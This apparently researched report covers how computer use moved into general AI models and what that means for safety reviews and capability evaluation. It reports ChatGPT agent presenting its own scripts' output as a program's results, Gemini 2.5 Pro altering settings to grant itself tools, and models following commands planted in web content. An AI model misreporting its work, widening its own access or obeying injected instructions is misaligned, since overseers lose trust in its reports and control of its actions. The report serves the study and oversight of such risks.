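# How building tools such as computer use into general AI models changes capability evaluation and safety review

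## How computer use moved from separate models into general ones

"Computer use" is an AI model's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen. The model takes in a screenshot and outputs a click, keystroke or scroll, which other software carries out. OpenAI and Google first released this ability separately from their main models, OpenAI in an agent named Operator in January 2025 and Google in a dedicated model, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, in October 2025. During 2026 both companies moved it into the general models that their customers also use for writing, coding and search. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had offered it in a general model since October 2024.

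Moving computer use into general models changes how companies check their models for danger. When computer use had its own model, a company could test, restrict or withdraw that model without affecting its others. With a general model, reviewers have to decide which tools to examine and which to switch on during tests. The company also needs a way to keep one ability from risky customers without withdrawing the whole model. Because general models change every few months, reviewers have to judge how far the results for the last version still hold for the new one.

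### Terms

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, image or file, into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model, first on huge amounts of text and other data (pre-training), then on narrower material (post-training) so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests and handles particular kinds of task. Developers release a general model for many kinds of task, whereas they give a specialised model extra training for one kind and sell it separately for that purpose.

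On its own, a language model can only produce output such as text, so it cannot open a web page. Developers therefore train models to write tool calls (Google and others also say function calls), which are short structured messages that name an action and its details. Software outside the model reads the message, performs the action and sends back the result. Some tools come from the customer, who describes a function to the model and writes the code behind it. A built-in tool comes from the model's developer, who has trained the model to use it and offers it ready-made. The software that supplies the model's instructions and tools and carries out its actions is called a harness or scaffold.

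Developers publish their tests in a model card or system card. One example is *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The laboratory intends its cards to cover known limitations, mitigations and safety performance, and may revise a card after publication. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, for instance in hacking, at which a company's own safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Google's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI has a level named "High", and treated GPT-5.4 as High in cybersecurity when it released the model in March 2026.

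### One task, step by step

Suppose a travel company builds an agent on a Gemini model, and a customer asks it to find a flight from San Francisco to Hawaii on 30 June, returning on 6 July. The request is an example from Google's *Computer use*, the company's guide for software developers. The work then goes in a circle:

1. The travel company's software sends the model the customer's request and a screenshot of the browser window. It also sends a setting that switches on the computer-use tool and states whether the screen belongs to a browser, a phone or a desktop.
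2. The model replies with a tool call. In Google's sample the call is a click at x = 450, y = 120, with a line of explanation: the click is on the search box, to type the destination. The coordinates refer to a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, whatever the size of the real screen.
3. The travel company's software converts the grid position into pixels. On a window 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the click lands 648 pixels from the left and 108 from the top. An automation library such as Playwright then presses the mouse button there.
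4. The software takes a new screenshot and sends it back, with the address of the current page, as the result of the tool call. The model proposes the next action, and the circle starts again from step 2.

The work ends when the model replies without a tool call. Developers usually also limit the number of rounds. Google's sample program stops after five, and a similar one in Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* stops after ten.

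In this arrangement, the developer supplies the machine and Google never touches the customer's browser. Google recommends an isolated machine, such as a virtual machine or container. Claude works the same way. The programmer Simon Willison tried Anthropic's version on the day of its release and put this point first in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024): "You provide the computer". He contrasted this with OpenAI's Code Interpreter, where the machine comes with the service.

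Safety checks can interrupt the loop at several points. Google can scan incoming screenshots for indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect the model. If the scan finds such instructions, execution stops. The scan is off unless developers turn it on.

A safety system at Google also checks the model's proposed action before it is carried out, and classes it as allowed, needing the user's confirmation, or blocked. Its policies cover payments, changes to health, financial or government records, outgoing messages, new accounts, changes to files, cookie and privacy prompts, and legal agreements. Developers can turn off some of these policies in advance. In Google's example, a developer turns off the policy on modifying data for an agent that archives old log files.

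The developer's software performs the click, so much depends on what that software does with the verdict. Google Cloud's terms of service forbid developers to bypass a request for human confirmation. But in the published code, the developer's program fills in the field that tells Google a user has agreed, so this requirement appears to be more contractual than technical. Anthropic similarly advises developers to ask a human before any action with real consequences and to limit the agent to a list of approved websites. It also warns that Claude will sometimes follow commands it finds in web content, even against the user's instructions.

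This was largely in place before the merger. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) describes the same loop of screenshot, proposed action, execution and new screenshot. The interface was already called `computer_use`, and a safety service outside the model assessed each step before execution. Google later changed mainly the model inside the loop.

### Skill, tool and access

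Saying that a model "has" computer use can refer to a trained skill, a tool or access, which often arrive on different dates. The trained skill is what the model can do once a harness sends it screenshots and carries out its clicks. The tool is the official interface for using that skill, with a fixed list of actions, instructions for developers and safety checks. Access means which developers may call the tool and which ordinary users get a finished product that contains it.

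Gemini 3.5 Flash shows that a model can be skilled at computer use before the tool is available. Google released the model on 19 May 2026. According to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, a launch report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, computer use was not yet available. But Google DeepMind's model card from that month lists a score of 78.4% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks that a model performs through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The model's predecessor, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 65.1%.

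According to Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the company's testers defined screen actions as custom functions the model could call, and carried them out with pyautogui, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard. They allowed up to 100 steps per task and averaged the results of five runs. They used the same public interface and model name as any customer, so a competent developer could in principle have built something similar on the day of release, without the official tool or the checks that come with it.

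Google launched the tool for this model on 24 June, five weeks later. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reported the same benchmark score, 78.4, that week. So the launch made an existing skill easier to use and added Google's safeguards, but no published score indicates that it made the model better at operating a screen.

In *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Quiros (2026) wrote that Google had used adversarial training aimed at computer use, in which a model trains on simulated attacks to learn to resist them. He did not say when this training took place. It may have happened before May, or Google may have updated the model between then and the tool's announcement without renaming it. Google's list of changes for developers shows a new tool on 24 June but no new model, which makes the earlier date more likely but not certain.

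### Anthropic: a general model from the start

Anthropic announced computer use on 22 October 2024 as a public beta for developers. It was part of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the company's ordinary model at the time, which people used for coding and conversation. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic claimed to be the first frontier developer to offer the ability in public beta. It said it wanted to teach Claude general computer skills, so that the model could work with programs people already use, instead of building a specific tool for each task.

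Anthropic wrote that Claude had practised computer use on only a few simple programs, including a text editor and a calculator, and that for safety reasons the model had no internet access during that training. The researchers were surprised by how fast the skill carried over to other programs. They credited the combination of this training with Claude's other skills, which let it break a written request into steps and retry when something failed. This is the developer's own account, and no outside test of the training supports it. If it is right, a capable general model can learn screen control with a little targeted training, so screen control is not a separate module that a company could easily leave out.

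Even so, the first version was weak. On the original OSWorld benchmark, it completed 14.9% of tasks using only screenshots, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system. When allowed more steps, it completed 22.0%. Anthropic acknowledged that it had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming, and told developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

At launch, Anthropic made the upgraded model available to all its users, but only developers using its programming interface (API) could have it operate a computer. People who chatted with Claude in the app were using a model with the skill but had no official way to apply it. According to the blog essay *How Anthropic Trained Computer Use* (2026), Anthropic opened computer use to Pro and Max subscribers in March 2026 through a product named Claude Cowork, about 17 months after developers got it.

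### OpenAI: from Operator to GPT-5.4

OpenAI began with a finished consumer product, Operator, which it released in January 2025 to work in a web browser on the user's behalf. Operator used the Computer-Using Agent (CUA), a model OpenAI had trained for the job. The overview *Anthropic Computer Use* contrasts OpenAI's consumer interface with the toolkit Anthropic offered developers for Claude. In July 2025 OpenAI followed Operator with ChatGPT agent, which brought screen control into its main chat product, although as a distinct mode.

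OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and described it as its first general-purpose model with native computer use. It offered the ability in Codex, its coding agent, and to developers through the API. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, slightly above the 72.4% that OpenAI reports for people. GPT-5.2, the general model before it, had scored 47.3%.

Whether GPT-5.4 was "first" depends on how one classifies GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI marketed for coding. GPT-5.3-Codex scores 74.0% on the same test when a new setting preserves the full resolution of the screenshots (OpenAI had earlier reported 64.7%). By that measure, it was already nearly as good at computer use as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 combined that model's strengths with general reasoning and office work in a single product. OpenAI's claim holds only for its own models, since Anthropic had by then been offering computer use in a general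 model for more than 16 months.

ChatGPT subscribers received GPT-5.4 on the same day, as GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI promised them better planning and web research, but reserved the native computer-use feature for Codex and the API. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, OpenAI reported a score of 92.8% for GPT-5.4, compared with 70.9% for Agent Mode, the browser agent already available to users in ChatGPT Atlas. For a while, then, the public product with screen control was much less capable than what developers could build.

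### Google: a separate model, then two dates for the merger

Google's history is harder to establish because two of its own accounts disagree. Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use to developers in preview on 7 October 2025. Google DeepMind described it as a specialised model that used the visual understanding and reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company's leading general model, on which it was built. It worked best in web browsers, showed promise on phones, and was not yet ready to control a desktop. Before the preview, versions of the model had already been running in Project Mariner, an experimental browser agent, and in parts of AI Mode in Google Search.

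In June 2026 Quiros wrote that computer use had previously been available only as this standalone model. The dated list of changes that Google (2026) keeps for developers who use the Gemini API gives a different sequence:

| Date | What Google did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | Released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as a separate model, in preview | Google DeepMind |
| 18 November and 17 December 2025 | Released previews of two general models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Google |
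| 21 January 2026 | Pointed the shortcut name for "latest Flash model" to the Gemini 3 Flash preview | Google |
| 29 January 2026 | Added the computer-use tool to the Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash previews | Google |
| 19 May 2026 | Released Gemini 3.5 Flash in finished form and moved the shortcut name to it | Google |
| 24 June 2026 | Added the computer-use tool to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in public preview | Google |
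| 8 October 2026 | Retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and routed its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google |

Other Google documents support the January date. In a note on the reference page for its older *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, Google told developers that Gemini 3 Pro and Flash had computer use built in and needed no separate model. Google last updated that page on 28 April 2026, almost two months before Quiros's announcement. Google Cloud's guide lists both the Gemini 3 Flash preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash as models for the tool. On Google's developer forum, a user complained in a post titled *Future of Computer Use* of a success rate below 50% with the Gemini 3 Flash preview, and discussed it alongside the 2.5 model as an option for computer use.

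Neither of two narrower readings makes Quiros's June statement true. He may have been counting only finished releases, which would exclude the Gemini 3 previews but not Gemini 3.5 Flash. But that would also exclude Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which never got past preview in Google's announcements, so computer use would not have been available earlier at all. He also wrote of the "main" Flash model, but a developer who asked Google for its latest Flash model between late January and mid-May would have been sent to the Gemini 3 Flash preview, which had the tool.

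A better explanation is that the tool gained features. With Gemini 3 Flash, developers who wanted to control a phone had to write their own functions for actions such as opening an app or pressing and holding a point, and had to exclude actions that made sense only in a browser. Gemini 3.5 Flash came with ready-made settings for browser, phone and desktop, the three environments Quiros stressed. The June version also added the model's stated reason for each action, adjustable safety policies and the scan for prompt injection. Still, the separate model was not the only earlier version, since Gemini 3 Flash also supported computer use.

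Google's first general models with computer use are therefore best dated to 29 January 2026, and the expanded tool in a finished general model to 24 June 2026. The Decoder repeated the claim about the standalone model in its news report. Readers who rely on the announcement alone will date the merger five months too late.

On 19 May, Google moved the shortcut name from a model that had the computer-use tool to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which did not have it until 24 June. According to Google's published dates, a developer who followed the shortcut would have gained the tool in January, lost it in May and regained it five weeks later, while the underlying skill rose on Google's own benchmark.

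Google shut down the separate model soon afterwards, on 28 July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), an outside log of changes to Google's documentation. Google advised users to move to Gemini 3.8 Flash or another Gemini 3 model with the tool built in. Its current guide describes computer use as a feature of Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models in general.

### Why the developers merged them

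Google's most plainly stated reason is that real tasks mix several kinds of work. Quiros pointed out that Gemini could already call functions and use built-in tools such as Google Search and Google Maps. With screen control in the same model, one agent can do all of it. An agent booking a venue, for example, might look up candidates on Maps, fetch the budget from the company's accounts through a custom function, and then fill in a booking form on a website that has no API. If screen control were in a separate model, someone would have to write software to pass the task and its context between the two. On 18 March 2026, Google made it easier to combine these kinds of work when it began letting developers use built-in tools and custom functions in a single request.

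A general model can also process more of a task at once. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use accepted text and images, up to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Google's *Gemini 3 Flash preview* lists a limit about eight times as high for Gemini 3 Flash, which also accepts video, audio and PDF files. The document lists computer use as one feature among others, between code execution and file search. The higher limit is useful because each round of the loop adds another screenshot to the record, and Google and OpenAI both advertise their merged models for long tasks.

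OpenAI stressed the link between computer use and programming. GPT-5.4 can click through a website from screenshots, and it can also write code that drives the browser directly. OpenAI released an experimental add-on for Codex that lets the model build a web application, open it, test it and correct it. This work alternates between coding and screen control, so splitting it between two models would be awkward. OpenAI also gave simpler model selection in Codex as one reason for the version number 5.4.

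Merging also avoids the problem of a specialised model going out of date, though neither company mentions this advantage. The version of Gemini 2.5 Computer Use available to developers was not updated after October 2025, while Google kept releasing new general models. The developer on Google's forum called it "pretty outdated" and asked whether a successor was coming. When the skill is built into the general model, each new release can include computer use, and the company doesn't need a second line of development. However, the skill can also change whenever the model does, with no separate release to draw attention to the change.

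The evidence that merging improves performance is thin. In its announcement, OpenAI quoted a customer who had tested GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 property-tax and homeowners'-association websites. The customer reported that the model succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time, compared with roughly 73% to 79% for earlier CUA models, and finished about three times faster. Direct comparisons between a general model and its specialised predecessors are rare, but OpenAI chose this testimonial, and GPT-5.4 was also much newer than the models it was compared with. Google's model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash compares it with other general models but leaves out Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, so it doesn't help separate the effect of merging from ordinary progress.

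Google still released new specialised models for robotics, transcription and speech between July and September 2026. Computer use may have been easier to build into a general model because it relies largely on abilities that such a model needs anyway. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.4's gains in computer use to better general visual perception, which also helps the model read documents and charts.

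## What a safety review covers when the tool is part of the model

When a model comes with built-in tools, reviewers have to decide whether to review the model or the system that people will use. The model is the trained weights, which reviewers can test with whatever instructions and tools suit the question. The system also includes the model's tools, the harness and the safeguards. Google and OpenAI took different approaches with their first computer-use models, and neither approach is easy to apply to a general model.

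### Reviewing a model and reviewing a system

Results about a model can apply to many products. If a model lacks the chemistry knowledge to help a poisoner, putting it in a new app will not add that knowledge. But reviewers who look only at the model can miss what a tool adds. With a browser, a model can look up facts it couldn't otherwise provide and make purchases it could otherwise only describe. Reviewing only the model also reveals little about safeguards outside it, such as filters and requests for confirmation.

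A system review covers those things, but its results apply only to the arrangement tested. A customer who gets the same model through an API can give it other tools and leave out the confirmation step. The developer can also change the system during the review. This seems to have happened in 2025 while SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, was examining OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent stopped working through long chains of searches and code and began to answer after one short step, usually about 15 seconds long. It then scored lower than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on the questions SecureBio was using at the time.

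Safeguards can also hide a system's capabilities, because a refusal looks the same as a failure in a test score. So OpenAI gave SecureBio a "helpful-only" version of the agent, which does not refuse dangerous requests, and then tested the safeguards separately. A sound review needs both steps, whichever unit it starts from.

### Why Google left its computer-use model out

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google tests its most advanced models for severe risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. It did not assess Gemini 2.5 Computer Use under this policy when it released the model in October 2025. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), the model was out of scope because customers could use it only through the computer-use tool, so "the scope of capabilities is limited to browser and mobile user interface controls".

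Written out in full, the argument has three steps:

1. Customers can use this model only through the computer-use tool.
2. Through that tool, the model can do nothing except control browser and phone interfaces.
3. A model that can only control such interfaces does not need an assessment for severe risks.

Google could guarantee that customers used only the one tool. It ran the model itself and offered it under a separate name, so it could reject any other kind of request.

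Limiting the model to clicks, typing and similar actions does not limit it to a narrow set of tasks, because people do much of their work with the same few actions. A browser gives access to email, banks, shops, cloud servers and websites that run code. Google plainly knew this, since it recommended the model for organising files and making appointments, trained it to recognise purchases, downloads and outgoing messages as high-stakes actions, and required human confirmation for sensitive steps.

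These precautions mostly concern everyday harm, such as a mistaken payment or a leaked record. The Frontier Safety Framework covers much larger harm, so Google could have been right that interface control alone is too weak to matter at that scale, but a company can test that claim.

OpenAI had tested it more than eight months earlier. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a set of tasks that check whether an AI agent working in a browser can help with steps in making a biological agent. Using only a browser, Operator logged in to a DNA supplier's website and reached the upload page for an order in ten out of ten attempts. It also found the right page for an Ebola virus genome in an online archive every time, but never copied the first 60 letters correctly. In two of ten attempts, it ran AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, in an online notebook and got a correct answer.

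The same tests provide the best evidence for Google's view. Operator succeeded in 1% of attempts across the whole set. OpenAI calls the three examples representative, but Operator succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts at them, so it must have done much worse on the other tasks. It often misread long strings of letters in screenshots. In a separate test, it created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI had built it on. OpenAI attributed these failures to Operator having to read everything from the screen and act through a cursor.

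In January 2025, working through a screen made Operator's model worse at dangerous tasks, but this handicap was unlikely to last. The model was weak, scoring 38.1% on the OSWorld benchmark, about half of what GPT-5.4 later scored on a revised version. A company that wants to rely on the handicap has to measure it again for each model. Google's card reports benchmark scores for ordinary web and phone tasks, but no test of this handicap.

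### What Google had found in the base model

Google could have given a better defence of the exclusion from its Frontier Safety Framework, because it had already assessed the base model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, under that framework. If the base model could not give serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack, extra training in operating an interface would probably not change that. In the card, Google relies on the base model's results for its general ethics and safety evaluations, but not to justify the exclusion.

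According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (17 June 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the Critical Capability Levels. In biology, it gave detailed and accurate answers but did not consistently help with the steps where an attacker is most likely to get stuck. In AI research, its best solutions scored between 50% and 125% of the best human ones, depending on the task, which was still below Google's alert threshold.

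In cybersecurity, however, the model passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1, the level at which a model would help enough with major cyberattacks to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. It solved six of twelve challenges that Google considers as hard as the work of an experienced professional. Google wrote that revisions in the next few months could produce a model that reached Cyber Uplift 1 itself.

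That warning weakens the defence. Google sets alert thresholds well below the critical levels, so that if a model stays under the alert threshold, its successors are unlikely to reach the critical level before the next regular round of tests. This margin makes it reasonable not to test every revision in full. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, so the margin was gone when Google released the Computer Use model, a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 weeks after the warning.

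This may matter less than it seems. Google promised to test cyber capabilities more often, and reported that no model had reached the critical level in the extra tests it had run by June. It may also have tested the Computer Use model without publishing the results. Its original cyber tests let Gemini run shell commands and Python scripts, which are usually more useful for hacking than mouse control, so a model that fails a hard challenge with those tools is unlikely to solve it by clicking.

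Cyber Uplift 1 concerns the cost of a whole attack, and some of the work in an attack, such as researching a target or opening accounts, takes place on ordinary websites. Google describes no cyber test in which the model did this work through a browser's interface.

The other base-model tests have similar gaps. Google's internal biology tests used multiple-choice and open written questions, which show what a model knows. They could not show whether a model can place an order with a supplier, which OpenAI tested with Operator. In its tests of AI research ability, Google left out two of the seven challenges in a public benchmark because they needed internet access, which it did not allow for security reasons.

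In one of Google's tests, "Disabled Tool", Gemini 2.5 Pro had to change configuration settings to give itself access to more tools, and it succeeded in 42% of 50 trials. It did badly on most of the related tests, and nothing suggests that it could have changed the settings on Google's servers. But the Computer Use model acts on the customer's machine, and Google does not control what other programs and settings the model can reach from there.

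Google had fairly good grounds for not repeating the full assessment in biology and AI research, and weaker grounds in cybersecurity. In both cases, the grounds come from the tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the restriction to one tool adds little to them.

### Why a general model cannot have the same exclusion

The first step of the card's argument does not hold for Gemini 3.5 Flash, because customers can have this model write code, search the web and call their own functions within one task. An agent could look up a known flaw in a website's software, write a program that exploits it, and then use the screen to change settings in the site's control panel. Even if interface control were harmless by itself, reviewers would have to consider it together with the model's other abilities.

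Leaving the official tool out of the review would not solve the problem, because the skill is in the model and works without that tool, as Google's benchmark runs showed.

Relying on an earlier safety assessment is harder to justify when computer use is part of the general model. Google had already assessed the parent model of Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and the extra training was narrow. When computer use is built in, reviewers have no separate parent model to rely on. They have only the previous version, which may differ from the new one in many ways besides computer use.

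### What OpenAI tested for Operator

For Operator, OpenAI reviewed what computer use added to an existing model, GPT-4o. Under its safety policy at the time, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI graded models in four areas: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, and autonomy. It carried over GPT-4o's grades for persuasion ("Medium") and cybersecurity ("Low") without new tests. It then chose the two existing tests that it thought computer use could plausibly affect and adapted them to a screen.

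One was the set of biological tasks described above. The other was a test of autonomous replication, which measures whether a model could get the money and computing power it would need to run copies of itself. Operator signed up with a cloud company and started a rented machine in 60% of attempts, and in 80% when given more detailed instructions. It never completed the main tasks that involved making money or running another language model. OpenAI considers a model dangerous in this area only if it does well on all the main tasks, so it graded Operator "Low" here too.

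This approach takes much less work than a full assessment and, unlike Google's, produces evidence about the tool, but it works only if the right tests are repeated. OpenAI assumed that computer use would not affect cybersecurity or persuasion, although an agent that can log in to websites and send messages might be useful for both. Operator had also received new training in reasoning, so GPT-4o's cybersecurity grade did not fully describe it. Still, OpenAI took less of a risk than Google did later, because GPT-4o had the lowest risk grade in cybersecurity, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had already passed a warning threshold.

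Inherited grades can also go out of date while the product keeps the same name. In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with one based on o3 and kept the same layers of safeguards, but left the API version on GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2025). After that, the grades from GPT-4o applied at most to the API version.

### ChatGPT agent: a rating for the combined system

ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. It combined Operator's visual browser with deep research, an earlier model OpenAI had trained to search the web, read files and use Python. It also had a terminal for running code and could connect to a user's files and other accounts. OpenAI treated the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent was the first OpenAI product to receive this classification.

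The new tools were only part of the reason. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice in this way, and that it was acting as a precaution. Its previous models had already come close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model across. The card's test results give a mixed picture of what browsing contributed:

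| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Effect of browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments (350 questions) | Above the human average of 40% | No gain over earlier models |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory methods (108 questions) | Best of the models tested, but below the median expert's 42% | Unclear |
| Practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print | Above 63%, the score of a strong individual expert, but no higher than the experts' joint answers (80%) | Some gain |
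| World-Class Biology (10 questions that SecureBio selected) | 4 correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 | Apparently large |
| Reproducing AI research papers | Similar to o3 | No gain |

Browsing seems to help most when the answer is scattered across the scientific literature. SecureBio chose the ten World-Class Biology questions because they required a thorough literature search and o3 usually got them wrong. The score of 4 against 1.5 therefore shows where browsing helps, but is weak evidence of how much it helps in general. Two virologists who spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the agent found that it was better than earlier models at locating obscure publications and could handle several connected requests at once.

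The agent was less reliable when it had to act. In one simulated task, SecureBio tested whether the agent could get around a control on access to pathogens, and it partly succeeded. In another, it failed to install a biological design program, wrote its own scripts instead, and presented their output as the program's results. Seven outside experts who each worked with the agent for three to five hours also found it weaker at carrying out tasks than at answering knowledge questions.

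None of these comparisons separates the effect of screen control from the effects of text browsing or the terminal. The case is a good reason to test tools in combination, but it is not evidence that screen control made the model more dangerous.

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests used a slightly different setup from the system it was about to release. OpenAI gave the agent a Linux machine with hacking tools and relied on results from runs without browsing, because the agent might otherwise have looked up published solutions. The results were about the same as for o3. Excluding browsing was reasonable, but it meant the tests could not show what a browser adds to the agent's hacking ability.

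The system-level approach was most useful for the safeguards, because a review of the weights alone would have had no tool calls to check. OpenAI allowed the terminal to download only images and certain datasets, and it switched off the agent's memory of earlier conversations. It also set up an automated check for biological content in the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and its final answers. On deliberately difficult examples, the model that makes the final judgement caught 84% of the dangerous content.

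The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* criticised OpenAI for saying nothing about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and for apparently not measuring autonomy. OpenAI had measured one part of autonomy for Operator with its replication test. Between the releases of Operator and ChatGPT agent, it published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which concentrates on three categories of risk and lists autonomous replication among the areas for which OpenAI was still developing tests.

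As a result, OpenAI published no replication test for ChatGPT agent, even though it had more tools than Operator. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, lists several tests under "autonomy" in its entry *ChatGPT Agent*. But they measure whether the agent can do the work of a software engineer or AI researcher, not whether it can get hold of money and computers.

### How the rating moved to general models

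OpenAI first gave a precautionary "High" rating in biology and chemistry to an agent with several tools, and later gave the same rating to GPT-5's reasoning model, a general model.

OpenAI later concluded that GPT-5 had not reached "High" after all, but kept the rating for its more capable successors. In an addition of 17 March 2026 to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it cited a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. A broader estimate from the same trial put the benefit of AI at 1.42 times, but the 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 is compatible with no benefit or a considerable one.

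The trial is also relevant to the decision about ChatGPT agent, although OpenAI drew no conclusion about it. In SecureBio's tests, the agent's main advantage was finding and combining published information. The trial suggests that such help may make little difference to a novice at the laboratory bench. This does not make the precaution unreasonable, since OpenAI did not have this evidence in July 2025.

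### What OpenAI tested with tools in GPT-5.4

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI had to review the general model as a whole. The GPT-5.4 card includes a test of whether the model asks for confirmation at the right moments when it operates a computer. OpenAI previously fixed one confirmation policy in training, but it trained GPT-5.4 to follow a policy supplied with its instructions, which API customers can adjust. OpenAI also tested how the model handles hidden instructions in tool output and whether it avoids accidentally deleting users' work.

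The tests for severe risks used other tools. For hacking, OpenAI gave the model a Linux machine with a command line and standard attack software. The model solved 88% of professional-level challenges when allowed 12 attempts at each, and succeeded in 11 of 15 simulated network attacks. Irregular, an outside security company, tested it on 11 longer scenarios, and it solved five. For biology, OpenAI used four sets of written questions.

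OpenAI does not describe any of these tests as running through the computer-use tool. It had adapted two tests of severe risk so that Operator, which was bad at using a computer, took them through a screen, but it published no such tests for GPT-5.4, which is far better at it. The review covers computer use only in the part about whether the model behaves well.

More tests might not have changed GPT-5.4's ratings, since OpenAI already treated it as "High" in both biology and cybersecurity and applied the corresponding safeguards. A command line is also probably the stronger tool for most hacking. But more tests could still have helped the people designing the safeguards, who need to know how an attacker would use the model. They could also have helped assess autonomous replication, where the ability to sign up for services on ordinary websites may be most useful.

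### Whether a new tool triggers a review

Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) uses the model as its main unit of assessment. Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. Later versions that come mainly from the same original training run count as the same model. Google reassesses a later version only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the change could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks.

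A new tool is not on that list, so Google would have to decide that it amounts to a meaningful new capability. This is less likely because Google looks for such changes when it finishes a round of post-training. If it adds a tool to a model that already has the skill, as it appears to have done with Gemini 3.5 Flash, there is no new training to prompt the check. The framework allows Google to reassess risks after release "as appropriate", but leaves that decision to the company.

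Another provision could make up for this. Google says its testers try to use suitable scaffolding, so that they also assess the systems people are likely to build with a model. It was foreseeable in May 2026 that customers would use Gemini 3.5 Flash to operate computers. If the first assessment covered that use, the official tool would need little further review when it was released. Otherwise, the framework's rules for later versions might never require testers to assess it.

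Version 3.1 also makes the 2025 exclusion harder to defend. Google added a glossary in April 2026, six months after it released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Under the glossary's definition, that model would probably count as a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because both came from the same original training. Google would then have to ask whether the extra training had given the model meaningful new capabilities, and it could not answer that just by noting that customers had access to only one tool.

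OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, puts more weight on systems. According to OpenAI's summary of the 2025 version, it requires safeguards for "covered systems" that reach "High" capability. That term can include a model together with its tools, and OpenAI applied it that way to ChatGPT agent. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. In August 2026, the press reported that OpenAI would rewrite the framework.

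New tools led OpenAI to run new tests for severe risks on both Operator and ChatGPT agent. Both were new products with newly trained models, so these reviews do not show what OpenAI would do if it only enabled a tool in a model it had already released.

The two policies also differ in which risks they cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google has an exploratory critical level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. If a new tool allowed a model to contact thousands of people on social media, reviewers would have a reason to test for that risk under Google's framework, but not under OpenAI's unless the tool also raised concerns about biology, cybersecurity or AI research.

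## Measuring capability with tools switched on

Once reviewers decide to include a model's tools in the review, they must choose which ones to switch on for each test, and that choice can change which model scores higher. On CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about complex charts, Gemini 3.1 Pro beats Claude Sonnet 5 by 83.3% to 77.0% when neither has tools. With tools, Claude Sonnet 5 scores 88.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 83.2%, according to Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026).

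A score applies to a model in a specific configuration, which includes its tools, harness, instructions, and limits on time, steps or tokens. Changing any part of that configuration can change the score even when the model's weights stay the same.

Developers often put results from different configurations side by side in one table. When Google compared Gemini 3.5 Flash with other models, it tested its own models but took most competitors' scores from the competitors' own reports, usually at their highest reasoning setting. On one coding benchmark, it ran Gemini in an internal version of Antigravity, its coding software. On another, it reported only results from the benchmark's default harness.

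### Counting the configurations

Suppose a general model comes with five tools: web search, maps, code execution, file search and computer use. Each can be on or off, so there are 2⁵ = 32 configurations. If reviewers also compare three reasoning settings, two harnesses and three step limits, the number rises to 32 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 576.

Real models can have more tools than this. Google's developer page *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists those five and two others, function calling and a tool that reads web addresses supplied by the user. Turning each of the seven on or off gives 128 combinations, or 384 with the model's three thinking levels. The actual number is higher because a customer can define any number of functions.

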